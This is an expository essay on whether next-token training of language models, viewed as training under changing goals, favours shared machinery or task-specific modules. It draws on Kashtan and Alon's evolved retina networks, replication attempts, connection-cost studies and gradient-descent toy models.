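# Prompts as changing goals: does next-token training favour shared machinery or task-specific parts?

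## How one prediction loss contains many tasks

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it with a single, unchanging objective, which is to predict a very large body of text accurately. The texts vary greatly, so the model may have to translate a sentence to continue one page correctly and add three numbers to continue another. One line of argument treats this variety as a kind of training under changing goals. Some evolved networks became modular when their goal kept switching, so language models might be organised in a similar way. Judging this argument first requires understanding what the objective is and in what sense the goals change.

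### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.693 nats and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. For a document d of n tokens, the loss is the average over positions:

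ℓ(w, d) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(token j | tokens 1 to j − 1; w), with j running from 1 to n.

The letter w stands for the weights, the stored numbers that define the network. Training changes them in small steps, always in a direction that lowers the loss. Activations are the temporary numbers the network computes when it processes a text. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses this distinction to separate two kinds of adaptation. The weights change across many sequences during training, but during use they stay frozen and only the activations respond to the prompt.

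Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer has two main kinds of component. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe both as reading from and adding to a shared running sum, the residual stream. If h is the state of that sum when it enters a layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It scores each earlier position by how well a vector computed there matches a vector computed at the current position. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and adds to the current position the weighted average of what the earlier positions hold. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, passes each number through a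 simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the block's neurons. The MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's weights, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researcher's guide to these models.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 96 layers with 96 attention heads each, or 9,216 in total. Because each component adds its output to a shared sum, researchers can disable one and see which abilities get worse. It therefore makes sense to ask whether translation and addition use the same components.

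### The same loss, averaged over tasks

The training loss L(w) is the average of ℓ(w, d) over all documents. A task, in what follows, is the rule that links what a text has shown so far to what should come next. Suppose that documents arise in two steps, as Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, assume: first chance picks a task τ with probability P(τ), then it picks a document that fits the task. The average over documents then splits into an average over tasks and, inside it, an average over the documents of each task:

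L(w) = E[ℓ(w, d)] = Σ P(τ) · E[ℓ(w, d) | τ], with the sum running over tasks.

This is the ordinary rule for splitting an average into group averages. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) defines the loss using the right-hand form, with a different small language model as each task.

The left and right sides are the same function of the weights, and training minimises it in the same way whether or not anyone thinks of it as many tasks. "Changing goals" therefore describes the data. The goals don't strictly take turns during training, either. The smallest GPT-3 model used about half a million tokens for each weight update, or roughly 240 stretches of 2,048 tokens, so a single update averaged over a wide mix of documents.

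Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, makes the argument informally in *Some intuitions about large language models*, which describes next-word prediction as "massively multi-task learning". Continuing "The capital of Denmark is" takes world knowledge, and continuing "3 + 8 + 4 =" takes arithmetic. If a reviewer mentions laughing the whole time, continuing "the movie was" takes a judgement of sentiment. Wei writes the overall loss as a weighted sum of task losses, each with a tiny weight, so the tasks need not all improve when the total falls from 4 to 3. Grammar may have been perfect already while arithmetic got much better.

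### From p(output | input) to p(output | input, task)

The idea that a plain language model might learn tasks in this way goes back at least to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, starts from the usual view of learning a single task as estimating p(output | input). A general system should instead model p(output | input, task), because the same input may need different outputs for different tasks. For example, an English paragraph may need a French translation or a summary.

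Earlier multitask systems often specified the task through the architecture, for instance with a separate encoder and decoder for each task. Radford and colleagues instead wrote the task into the text, an approach they took from earlier work on question answering. A translation example becomes the sequence "translate to french", then the English text, then the French text. A language model can then estimate p(output | input, task) through ordinary next-token prediction, without task-specific components.

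Radford and colleagues also argue that the global minimum of the unsupervised objective is a global minimum of the supervised one. Supervised training on such sequences scores only the output tokens, while language modelling scores every token with the same formula, so a model that predicts every position as well as possible also predicts the output positions as well as possible. The argument is correct, but real training stops short of the minimum. Before that point, a model of limited size can gain more by improving on common, easy tokens than on rare answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, lists the equal weighting of all tokens as a limitation. Radford and colleagues call the setting a toy one, and report that in preliminary experiments large models did learn several tasks this way, though much more slowly than with explicit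 supervision.

Web pages are rarely laid out as task, input and output. Radford and colleagues speculated that a language model with enough capacity would still learn to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in text, because doing so improves its predictions. They trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web documents, which included demonstrations such as English articles that quote a French saying and then translate it. GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, a reading-comprehension test, matching or beating three of four baseline systems without using the test's roughly 127,000 training examples. On Natural Questions, another question-answering test, it scored only 4%. These results were suggestive evidence at best in 2019, but later models have left little doubt that the ability exists.

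### Why good prediction includes inferring the task

A small example shows why the speculation was reasonable. Suppose every training document applies one rule to a series of numbers. The rule is "double" in half of the documents and "add 2" in the other half. Only the answers matter, since the inputs are equally hard to predict under both rules.

Suppose a document follows one of two equally likely rules, "double" or "add 2", and begins with "2 to 4". Both rules turn 2 into 4, so they remain equally likely. The next input is 3, which becomes 6 under "double" and 5 under "add 2". The best available prediction gives each answer probability one half, and its loss is ln 2 = 0.693 nats whichever answer is correct. A model that puts 0.9 on 6 and 0.1 on 5 has a loss of 0.105 nats when the rule is "double" and 2.303 when it is "add 2", for a higher average loss of 1.204 nats.

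Now suppose the document continues with "3 to 6", which fits only doubling. A model that takes this pair into account can predict every later answer with certainty and incur no further loss. A model that ignores earlier pairs must keep giving each rule's answer a probability of one half. Over ten answers on which the rules disagree, its total loss is 6.93 nats, against 0.693 for the model that works out the rule. The loss therefore rewards task inference, meaning working out from the text which task applies, even though no term in it refers to tasks. Opening the document with "double each number" would remove the remaining 0.693 nats.

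More generally, with K equally likely tasks, an ideal predictor that is not given the task has a total loss at most ln K nats higher than one that is, however long the document is. This is because its averaged prediction gives the document at least 1/K of the probability that the correct task would give it. For a thousand tasks, the extra loss is at most 6.9 nats, whereas a model that never infers the task may incur more extra loss with every answer.

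Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, built a theory on this picture. The ideal prediction averages over tasks, each with the probability that the prompt has left it:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | τ, prompt) · p(τ | prompt).

They also trained networks on small synthetic documents, each generated from one hidden "concept". Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, both learned to infer the concept from examples in a prompt, and this ability depended on the data having that hidden structure. Their proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, which no real model does, so the proof is better evidence about what training on such data favours than about what any given network computes.

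Jiao and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity about the task as 1 minus the probability of the most likely task. In the number example, this ambiguity is one half at the start, still one half after "2 to 4", and zero after "3 to 6". They prove that further text lowers it on average. Particular additions can still raise it, such as an example that fits the most likely task badly.

Brown and colleagues described the same division of labour as two nested loops. In the outer loop, training slowly changes the weights over a huge number of documents. In the inner loop, the model adapts to a task through its activations as it reads a single sequence. They called the inner loop in-context learning, which here means doing a task that the prompt specifies with no change to the weights. GPT-3 typically received between 10 and 100 worked examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues left open whether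 the model learned such tasks afresh from the prompt or recognised them from training. They suspected that the answer differed by task, since translation has to be learned in training, while unscrambling the letters of a word looked more like something learned from the prompt.

### How many tasks does a document hold?

In the number example, each document has exactly one of two possible tasks, but tasks in ordinary text are much less clearly separated. In one sentence from GPT-2's training data, a speaker complains about the word "perfume" and says that it sounds better in French, "parfum". Continuing that sentence requires grammar, familiarity with how interviews read, and the translation of one word. Xie and colleagues use the example of an encyclopaedia biography, which moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation and can count as one task, "write a biography", or as several in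 a row. Wei identifies tasks at the level of single words. In a sentence about the transformer's invention, predicting "2017" is a factual recall task, and predicting the next token is a comma prediction task.

The boundary is also unclear at the other end of the scale. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose that any data in which earlier text substantially helps predict later text gives rise to some form of in-context learning. They include following instructions, playing a role, extending a time series, and working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". Tasks can also nest, since models given several related tasks in one prompt learn the later ones faster.

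The loss can be rewritten this way for any grouping of documents, even an arbitrary one such as grouping by length, so the formula cannot be used to determine how many tasks a corpus contains or where one ends. Researchers who want a definite answer build the data themselves. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), for example, includes a setting in which each task is a linear rule with its own coefficients. This makes the tasks clear but leaves some doubt about how far the findings apply to web text.

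### The argument and its possible conclusions

A module is a part of a network that does an identifiable job and depends little on the other parts.

1. Different documents call for different tasks, so the fixed next-token loss is an average over tasks.
2. A model can approach the lowest possible loss only if its predictions depend on the task that the text implies.
3. The right output for the same immediate input therefore changes from document to document, which amounts to a changing goal.
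4. Training under changing goals favours a particular internal organisation.
5. Next-token training therefore favours that organisation in language models.

The first premise follows by arithmetic, given a sensible list of tasks. The second holds wherever tasks require different continuations, as the number example shows, and the third restates the first two. The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, and people who accept it can still disagree about whether it favours shared machinery or task-specific parts.

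Next-token training may favour shared machinery, meaning components that do the same operation for many tasks and take the task as an input. In the number example, a single adder could compute 3 + b, with the earlier pairs setting b to 3 for doubling or to 2 for "add 2". Training may instead favour task-specific parts, which matter for one task or family of tasks and little for others. The network would then have one part that doubles, another that adds 2, and a switch that selects between them. Or training may favour neither, and the layout may depend on other things, such as the network's size or its random starting weights, or have no clean divisions at all.

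All of these networks could make the same predictions and so reach the same loss. Unlike the first three premises, which constrain what a model does, the fourth concerns how it is built. The best-known support for the fourth premise comes from evolved networks far smaller than any language model.

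## Evolved networks whose goal keeps switching

The fourth premise comes from evolutionary biology. Animals have separate hearts and livers, and the networks of interacting genes inside cells also fall into fairly distinct groups. Simulated evolution usually produces networks with nearly every part connected to nearly every other. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that this difference arises because the goal keeps changing in nature but stays fixed in most simulations.

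### The retina experiment

Kashtan and Alon tested the idea on logic circuits and on very small neural networks. The neural networks received pictures from a "retina" four pixels wide and two pixels high. Each pixel is on or off, so there are 256 possible pictures. Certain patterns in the left four pixels count as a left object, and certain patterns in the right four count as a right object. Under the goal "left AND right", the network should answer yes only if both objects are present. Under "left OR right", one object is enough.

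The networks learned by simulated evolution, not gradient descent. A program creates a population of random networks, scores each one on its answers, and makes more copies of the better ones, with small random changes to their connections. Some populations faced "left AND right" throughout. For others, Kashtan and Alon switched between the two goals after each short run of generations. Nothing in the picture shows which goal is in force (a prompt usually shows the task), so a population can adapt to a switch only through changes to its networks' weights.

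Kashtan and Alon called this scheme modularly varying goals. The goal switches repeatedly between goals built from the same subproblems, which here are finding the left object and finding the right one. Under the fixed goal, the networks evolved tangled connections. Under switching goals, they developed one group of neurons for each side of the retina and a small final part that combined the two answers. Only the final part had to change when the goal switched, and the populations adapted quickly. The shared subproblems mattered, because randomly varying goals did not produce modules in their study, according to the review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012).

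### Measuring modularity with Q

Kashtan and Alon judged modularity from the wiring, using a standard measure from network theory. Divide the neurons into groups. Let L be the number of connections in the whole network, l the number that run inside group s, and d the number of connection ends attached to that group's neurons. Then

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ], with the sum running over groups.

The fraction l/L is the share of connections that stay inside the group. The squared term is roughly the share that would stay inside if the same connection ends were paired at random. A program searches for the division with the highest Q, and that value is the network's score.

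Two triangles of neurons joined by a single connection have 7 connections in total. Each triangle has 3 internal connections and 7 connection ends, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.36. Without the connection between the triangles, Q rises to 0.5. Treating the whole network as one group always gives Q = 0.

Even a random network has some division that looks modular by luck. Kashtan and Alon therefore rescaled the score:

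Qm = (Q − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand),

where Qrand is the average for random networks and Qmax is the highest value that a comparable network could reach. A network no more modular than chance then scores 0, and the most modular one possible scores 1.

Q measures a network's wiring and does not directly measure function. Two strong connections still count as two even if they cancel each other out. A high Q is therefore only indirect evidence of modules in the sense used here, since a module must also do an identifiable job.

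### Why switching might favour modules

The proposed mechanism is about how much of the network has to change after a switch. In a later version of the retina task, from *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013), networks have up to 129 adjustable numbers with five possible values each, which makes about 10⁹⁰ possible networks.

Suppose a modular network of this kind has one neuron that outputs +1 when the left object is present and −1 when it is absent, and another that does the same for the right object. The output neuron adds these two values and a threshold b, and outputs yes if the total is not negative. With b = −1, the total is 1 for two objects, −1 for one and −3 for none, so the network computes "left AND right". With b = +1, the totals are 3, 1 and −1, so it computes "left OR right". Evolution can therefore switch the network between these goals by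 changing only b, leaving the other 128 numbers as they are.

When the goal switches, a tangled network may need changes throughout to produce the right answer, and a mutation that helps with one picture can spoil the answer to another. Modular networks recover their score sooner after each switch and so leave more descendants, though a tangled network can be just as accurate once it has had time to adapt.

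Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, studied this idea in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Constant goals led to non-modular structures and slow convergence, while modularly varying goals led to modular structures and fast convergence, especially when the goals were hard. Modularity declined once the goals stopped varying, so in this model the modules last only if the goals keep switching.

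### A replication that found no modules

In 2022 a team at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, tried to reproduce the neural-network result. According to *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022), the team wanted to know which conditions favour modularity in learned systems generally. It used the same retina and two goals. The networks were tangled under the fixed goal, as expected, but they were equally tangled under the switching goals. The team varied the mutation rate, the population size and the way of choosing parents, and still found no modules.

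This was not an exact replication, because the team used simpler procedures than Kashtan and Alon for choosing which networks reproduce. It also left out the logic circuits, so half of the original evidence went untested. The team argued that such details shouldn't matter if the effect is as general as the 2005 paper suggested. That is a fair point about generality, but it leaves open whether the original experiment works as described.

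Other simulations suggest that the effect is fragile. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, a study of evolved neural networks, cites earlier work in which the effect appeared only at certain switching frequencies and was absent in some types of network. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated gene networks evolved toward alternating targets, and modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters, even when only half of the target genes took part. However, those targets weren't designed around shared subproblems, which makes the study weaker evidence against Kashtan and Alon.

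The form of the mutations may matter as much as the goals. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo, Alon and colleagues (2013) compared mutations that add a random number to a connection's strength with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. Multiplication produced modules even without switching goals or a penalty on connections, whereas addition mostly produced none. This is plausibly because a connection near zero stays near zero under multiplication, so unneeded connections tend to disappear, while addition keeps bringing them back. Gradient descent also adds to each weight, although the amounts are far from random.

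### Tuning to one particular switch

The camp team's own explanation was that repeating one switch selects for networks tuned to that switch. A modular network adapts well to many changes of goal, but some non-modular network may adapt just as well to the single change from AND to OR. If the same change recurs every few generations, selection does not favour the modular one.

The threshold example shows how this could happen. The output neuron only needs a quantity that is high when both objects are present, middling when one is, and low when neither is. Any set of connections that produces this quantity, even without two separate detectors, can switch between AND and OR by changing one threshold.

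As a remedy, the team proposed never repeating a goal, or repeating goals too rarely for a network to benefit from specialising in any one switch. Training would draw each new goal at random from a large set, all built from the same subproblems, so only solutions to those subproblems would stay useful from one goal to the next. The retina task has too few possible goals for this, because there are only 16 ways to turn two yes-or-no answers into a third. The team therefore suggested training a network on pictures of two handwritten digits to compute a times the left digit plus b times the right digit. The values of a and b would change after every few passes through the data, and the network would not receive them as inputs.

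The team also acknowledged that its evolutionary program might be unable to find modular solutions, whatever the goals. Clune and colleagues' experiments on the same retina task are relevant to both explanations.

### Modules from a cost on connections

Clune and colleagues kept the goal fixed at "left AND right" and penalised networks for their connections. The penalty was the sum of the squared connection lengths, with the neurons placed to keep that sum small. It affected selection only a quarter of the time, so accuracy still mattered more. Each condition had 50 runs, and each run evolved 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

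The median Q was 0.42 with the cost and 0.18 without it. These are plain Q values, so they aren't comparable with Kashtan and Alon's rescaled scores. Clune and colleagues also checked whether different parts of the network handled the left and right subproblems. The best two-way division of the network separated the left inputs from the right in 56% of runs with the cost and in none without it. In 39% of runs with the cost, and in none without it, the network contained a pair of neurons that perfectly answered the two subproblems. Results were similar when the cost was based on the number of connections instead of their length.

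Selecting for accuracy alone did not favour modular networks, because networks with many different levels of modularity and connection penalty were perfectly accurate. But nearly all the perfect networks with the lowest penalties were modular. The penalty also improved accuracy slightly, perhaps because it left fewer numbers to tune.

Clune and colleagues then moved perfectly accurate networks from one goal to the other, once only:

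| Change of goal | Median generations to adapt, with connection cost | Without |
|---|---|---|
| AND to OR | 3 | 65 |
| OR to AND | 12 | 222.5 |

This supports half of Kashtan and Alon's mechanism. Networks that evolved under a connection cost were more modular and adapted much faster to a new goal with the same subproblems, although they had never faced a switch before. The cost still applied after the goal changed, so it may have sped up adaptation directly as well as through modularity.

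Clune and colleagues also ran the original treatment, with switching goals and no connection cost. At its strongest, switching alone produced about as much modularity as the connection cost did under a fixed goal. The effect weakened when the goal switched too slowly, and combining switching with a cost gave more modularity than the cost alone. So repeating the same two goals can produce modules. The camp team's diagnosis may describe the team's own networks, but it can't hold in general. A difference in the evolutionary program now seems a more likely cause of the failed replication, since Clune and colleagues had closely copied Kashtan and Alon's mutation scheme.

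For the argument about language models, the connection cost is a rival explanation because it produces modules without any change of goal. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended the idea beyond evolved networks. It added a connection cost to small reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards, and found separate parts for horizontal and vertical navigation. Raising the cost far enough made the agents' performance collapse.

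In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) used gradient descent to train on five arithmetic rules at once, such as a + b and a × b. They added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes unneeded weights to zero. They then silenced weights one at a time and scored how concentrated each weight's effect was on a single rule. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The earliest layer remained largely shared between rules.

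This result may not apply to language models, for two reasons. Shi and colleagues gave each rule its own outputs, which probably encourages specialisation in the layers nearest the outputs, whereas a language model uses the same outputs for every task. They also found much weaker specialisation when they penalised squared weights. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, which resembles that penalty more than the one that produced clear modules.

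### What counts as a modular change of goal?

Kashtan and Alon gave examples of modularly varying goals but no general definition, so the camp team proposed one. Let L₁ and L₂ be the loss functions of two goals. The change from L₁ to L₂ is modular if some network N₁ does well on L₁, some network N₂ does well on L₂, and the two networks have identical parameters except within a single submodule. For simplicity, the team took "does well" to mean reaching the lowest possible loss in a network with plenty of parameters. The AND and OR networks above meet the definition because they differ only in one threshold.

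One reader pointed out that spare parameters make the definition trivial, because with enough of them every pair of goals satisfies it. Suppose a network can do either task with a tenth of its parameters. N₁ could use that tenth to translate and N₂ could use the same tenth to add, with the remaining nine tenths identical and useless in both. The two networks would then differ in only one submodule, so the change from translation to addition would count as modular even though the parameters they share don't help with either task.

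The team accepted the point. A natural fix is to require that the shared parameters be necessary for both goals, as the object detectors are in the retina networks. The team hoped to measure this kind of relevance by how much information a module shares with the network's output. The fix matters a good deal for language models because they have billions of parameters, so almost any two text tasks would count as modularly related under the original definition, and we couldn't use that label to predict anything about how a model is built.

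### Switching goals under gradient descent

Another reader tried a version of the digit proposal, using gradient training instead of evolution. Some networks always learned to output x + y, the sum of two handwritten digits. Others learned to output ax + by. Here a and b were random non-zero whole numbers between −8 and 8 that changed every 10 passes through the data. Training lasted 100 passes, and a and b were both 1 for the last 10, so all the networks finished on the same goal.

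To measure modularity, the reader kept one digit fixed, swapped the other for a random one, and recorded how far the activations moved relative to their size:

|v − w| / √(|v| |w|),

where v and w are the activations before and after the swap. If each digit has its own part of the network, the part that handles the fixed digit shouldn't move, so a lower score is supposed to mean more modularity. The average was about 0.68 for the fixed goal and 0.55 for the varying goals, a fall of roughly a fifth and in the direction that the theory predicts.

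This is weak evidence, because there were only about four runs of each kind and some networks with varying goals failed to learn anything. The reader was also rightly dissatisfied with the measure, because the score can't distinguish a clean separation from some complete mixtures. For example, the two neurons in one layer might hold x and y, while those in another hold (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, so that both depend on both digits. Changing x by 1 moves the activations by a distance of 1 in either layer, and the overall size of the activations is also the same.

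One report on larger problems is more favourable. *Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2020) took up Kashtan and Alon's idea as a remedy for networks that lose old skills when they learn new ones. Chen's *2021 Fiscal Year Final Research Report*, which summarises a project at the Kyoto Institute of Technology, reported that repeatedly switching goals on realistic data sets produced a highly modular network that forgot less.

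The camp team also wondered whether ordinary training already involves something like a varying goal. Stochastic gradient descent computes each update from a small random sample of the data, so the loss it lowers differs a little from step to step. That might explain why some researchers had found modular structure in image networks trained without switching goals. But that finding is doubtful. According to Daniel Filian, one of those researchers, the networks were no more modular than chance would produce when modularity was measured a different way.

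The timing also differs from the retina experiment, where each goal lasted long enough for the population to adapt to it before the next switch. This repeated adaptation gave modular networks their advantage. In gradient descent, each random sample lasts for only one update, which barely moves the weights. Over many updates, the weights mostly follow the average loss. The variation is even milder in language models, because each update already averages over many documents.

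## What changes when the task is stated in the input

The input in the retina experiments did not reveal the goal change, so the networks could adapt to this hidden change only by changing their weights. A prompt such as "translate to french" signals the goal change in the input, so a network can adapt with its weights fixed. The evolutionary argument applies to language models only if signalled changes also favour some internal organisation.

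### Activations adapt while weights average

When the goal changes without any signal in the input, a network keeps giving answers that suit the old goal until its weights change. Modular retina networks gained their advantage during this period. When a language model translates one prompt and adds numbers in the next, only its activations change, so there is no period of poor performance during which a modular model could gain an advantage.

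The weights change during training, but each update combines many documents, so the weights don't adapt to one task at a time. If changing a weight helps translation but harms addition, both effects count in the same update.

Some task changes remain hidden. The text can fit more than one task, as "2 to 4" fits both doubling and adding 2, and then a model can do no better than split its probability between the possible answers. Developers also train finished models further on new data, and if nothing in the text marks the new behaviour, the weights have to change. The argument about prompts, however, concerns tasks that the text does reveal.

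The camp team's definition of a modular change of goal also stops being informative when the task is stated in the input. It requires two successful networks that differ only within one submodule, but a language model that can both translate and add counts as both networks, with no difference between them. Every pair of tasks the model can do therefore meets the definition, whether the model uses the same machinery for both or keeps them entirely separate. Requiring the common weights to be necessary for both tasks would distinguish those two layouts, but it wouldn't explain why training should prefer one of them, since no network has to get from one set of weights to another.

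### Two tasks and one adjustable number

For example, suppose a network outputs a number t. Task A has the loss (t − 1)²/2 and task B has the loss (t + 1)²/2, so the best output is 1 for A and −1 for B. If the input doesn't indicate the task, t is a single adjustable number used for both.

Gradient descent moves t against the slope of the loss, which is t − 1 for A and t + 1 for B. With a step size of 0.1, each step on A removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. Fifty steps on A, starting from −1, bring t to 0.99. When the task switches to B, the loss jumps to almost 2 and t returns to about −1. Long alternating blocks therefore make t swing between roughly 1 and −1 throughout training.

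Shorter blocks shrink the swing. If the task alternates at every step, t ends up moving between about 0.05 and −0.05. Mixed batches, which contain both tasks in equal parts, remove the swing entirely. Their loss is

½ · (t − 1)²/2 + ½ · (t + 1)²/2 = (t² + 1)/2,

which is lowest at t = 0, where it equals 1/2. The network then does both tasks equally badly, because a single number can't be right for both.

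Now add a cue c to the input, with c = 1 for A and c = −1 for B. The right output always equals c. Suppose the network computes t = wc, with a single weight w. Because c² = 1, the loss on either task is

(wc − c)²/2 = (w − 1)²/2,

and w = 1 brings it to zero. Both tasks now move the same weight in the same direction.

Another network might have two weights, a for inputs with c = 1 and b for inputs with c = −1. It also reaches zero loss, with a = 1 and b = −1. The two networks give identical outputs on both tasks, so the loss doesn't determine whether a network learns the shared rule or the separate ones, but at least four other factors can.

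Training dynamics can favour the shared weight, because gradient descent learns it faster than the separate weights. Every example in a mixed batch moves the shared weight, but only half move each separate weight. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the shared weight comes within 0.1 of its target after 22 steps, and the separate weights take 45.

Regularisation, a penalty on the weights, can also affect which solution a network learns. Suppose a network has both routes and adds their outputs. The loss is then zero for any value of w, provided a = 1 − w and b = w − 1. The sum of the absolute weights is lowest for the purely shared solution, at 1, against 2 for the purely separate one. The sum of the squared weights is lowest, at 2/3, for a mixture with w = 2/3, a = 1/3 and b = −1/3. Plain gradient descent from zero ends at the same mixture. Weight decay acts much like a penalty on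 the sum of squares, so in this example it favours neither the purely shared nor the purely separate solution.

If an unseen task has the cue c = 3 and the right answer is 3, the shared rule already gives that answer, while the separate weights have no entry for that cue.

The loss favours separate weights when the shared rule is too simple to fit both tasks. Suppose task B requires −3 instead of −1. The single weight then settles at w = 2, with a loss of 1/2 on each task, whereas separate weights still reach zero. Adding one adjustable number to the shared rule, so that t = wc + d, lets it fit both tasks exactly with w = 2 and d = −1. With this extra capacity, the loss again favours neither option.

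### Long blocks, and a race between pathways

Gradient descent can produce task-specific modules under hidden changes, but the conditions are particular. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, trained small networks on two tasks in alternating blocks, without ever revealing the task or the moment of the switch. The network's output was a weighted sum of two blocks of weights,

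y = g₁W₁x + g₂W₂x,

where the gates g₁ and g₂ are single numbers that control how much each block contributes. Gradient descent adjusted the gates as well as the weights.

The network could end up either forgetful or flexible. In the forgetful case, both blocks of weights kept changing to fit the current task, much as t did above, and overwrote what they had learned. In the flexible case, each block came to match one task, the gates switched between them, and adaptation got faster with each switch. A network that had learned three tasks in this way also adapted much faster to sums of those tasks.

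The flexible outcome generally needed gates that changed faster than the weights, a penalty that kept the gates positive and their total near 1, and sufficiently long blocks. For a network that has already specialised, Sandbrink and colleagues solved the dynamics exactly under a symmetry condition:

s = √(1 − (r/2)(1 − g²)).

Here s measures how specialised the weights are, with 1 meaning complete specialisation. The difference between the gates is g, and r is the gates' time constant divided by the weights'. During a switch, g passes from 1 through 0 to −1, so s falls no lower than √(1 − r/2). In the main simulation r was about 0.023, which gives a minimum of 0.994. If gates and weights change equally fast, the minimum is 0.71. Fast gates preserve the weights' specialisation because they remove most of the error before the weights have moved far.

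A prompt resembles this in that activations respond to it within a single pass through the network, faster than any gate could adjust through training. But next-token training mixes tasks within each batch, the opposite extreme from long blocks of one task. Sandbrink and colleagues found that specialisation grew with block length even when total training time stayed the same, so this mechanism gives little reason to expect separate parts in a language model.

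The closest theory suggests that training favours shared machinery when the input states the task. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies networks with several input domains and several output domains. Each task is a route from one input domain to one output domain, so 10 of each give 100 tasks. Gates supplied with the data open the correct input and output for each task, so the task is fully specified. A network can reach zero training error either by sending every route through one shared hidden layer or by giving each route its own pathway.

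But they learn at different speeds, for the same reason as w did above. All 100 tasks update the shared hidden layer, while only one task updates each dedicated pathway. In Saxe and colleagues' equations, the hidden weights learn at a rate proportional to the number of tasks that pass through them. When both layouts exist in one network, the shared one learns first and removes most of the error that the others could have learned from. Saxe and colleagues call this a race between pathways.

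Whether a network learns the shared solution affects how well it performs on tasks outside the training data. Once training covered roughly 40% of the routes, the network reliably learned the shared solution and also handled routes it had never trained on. The same threshold appeared with transformed versions of two standard image collections, in one case with 10,000 tasks. However, networks that started from large random weights learned the trained routes just as well but kept separate representations for each domain and failed on the untrained routes.

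Two features of this set-up favour sharing. Every route applies the same underlying rule, so a dedicated pathway could not do better, and the gates specify the task, so the network does not have to infer it. Language tasks overlap much less, and a language model has to infer the task from text.

*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* describes networks trained on two cued tasks, where one feature of the input mattered only in the first task and the other only in the second. Networks that started from large weights kept a general-purpose mixture of all the inputs. Networks that started from small weights learned to suppress the irrelevant feature in each task and placed the two relevant ones along perpendicular directions. In Saxe and colleagues' networks, small initial weights led to shared representations instead of separated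 ones, so they seem to let a network learn whichever layout suits the structure of its tasks. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) likewise found that the initial weights strongly affect whether neurons specialise in networks that learn one task after another.

### The case for shared machinery

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) makes a broader argument for sharing in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. He notes that people can take on nearly arbitrary jobs, from finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice to moderating an online debate, and don't seem to need a new mental procedure for each one. He explains this with general-purpose search, a process that takes in a problem or goal from a wide class and returns a plan for it. The goal is an input, so the same process can serve a new goal without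 being rebuilt.

A route planner, for example, takes a start and a destination as inputs. To plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for routes to San Francisco or Sacramento by running the same procedure with different inputs. A planner that could only search for routes to Seattle couldn't find these intermediate routes. Even a system with one final goal can therefore benefit from search machinery that accepts many goals.

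Search over realistic problems is too slow without heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow the options. If every goal needed its own heuristics, the case for shared machinery would be much weaker. Wentworth argues that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. One general way to produce them is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use its solution as a guide. In a maze, for instance, ignoring the walls leaves the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a fair guide to which passages to try first. Heuristics can be reused for different goals when the constraints stay the same. On a road map, straight-line distance works for most pairs of cities, and someone with a full calendar does well to look for a free slot first, whether they are planning a grocery trip or a holiday.

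The counterpart for a language model would be that grammar, facts and common patterns of reasoning stay the same from prompt to prompt, while the task varies. Components that handle the stable part could then take the task as an input. These shared components are an alternative to task-specific parts, but they might still be modules, since a reusable search process, for example, does an identifiable job.

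Wentworth uses compactness to explain why training would find the shared solution. If a solution needs few of a network's parameters, the rest can vary without spoiling it. Many settings of the weights then implement that solution, so training is more likely to land on one of them. A varied set of problems requires a general solution, and compactness favours building it from a few general pieces rather than many specialised ones.

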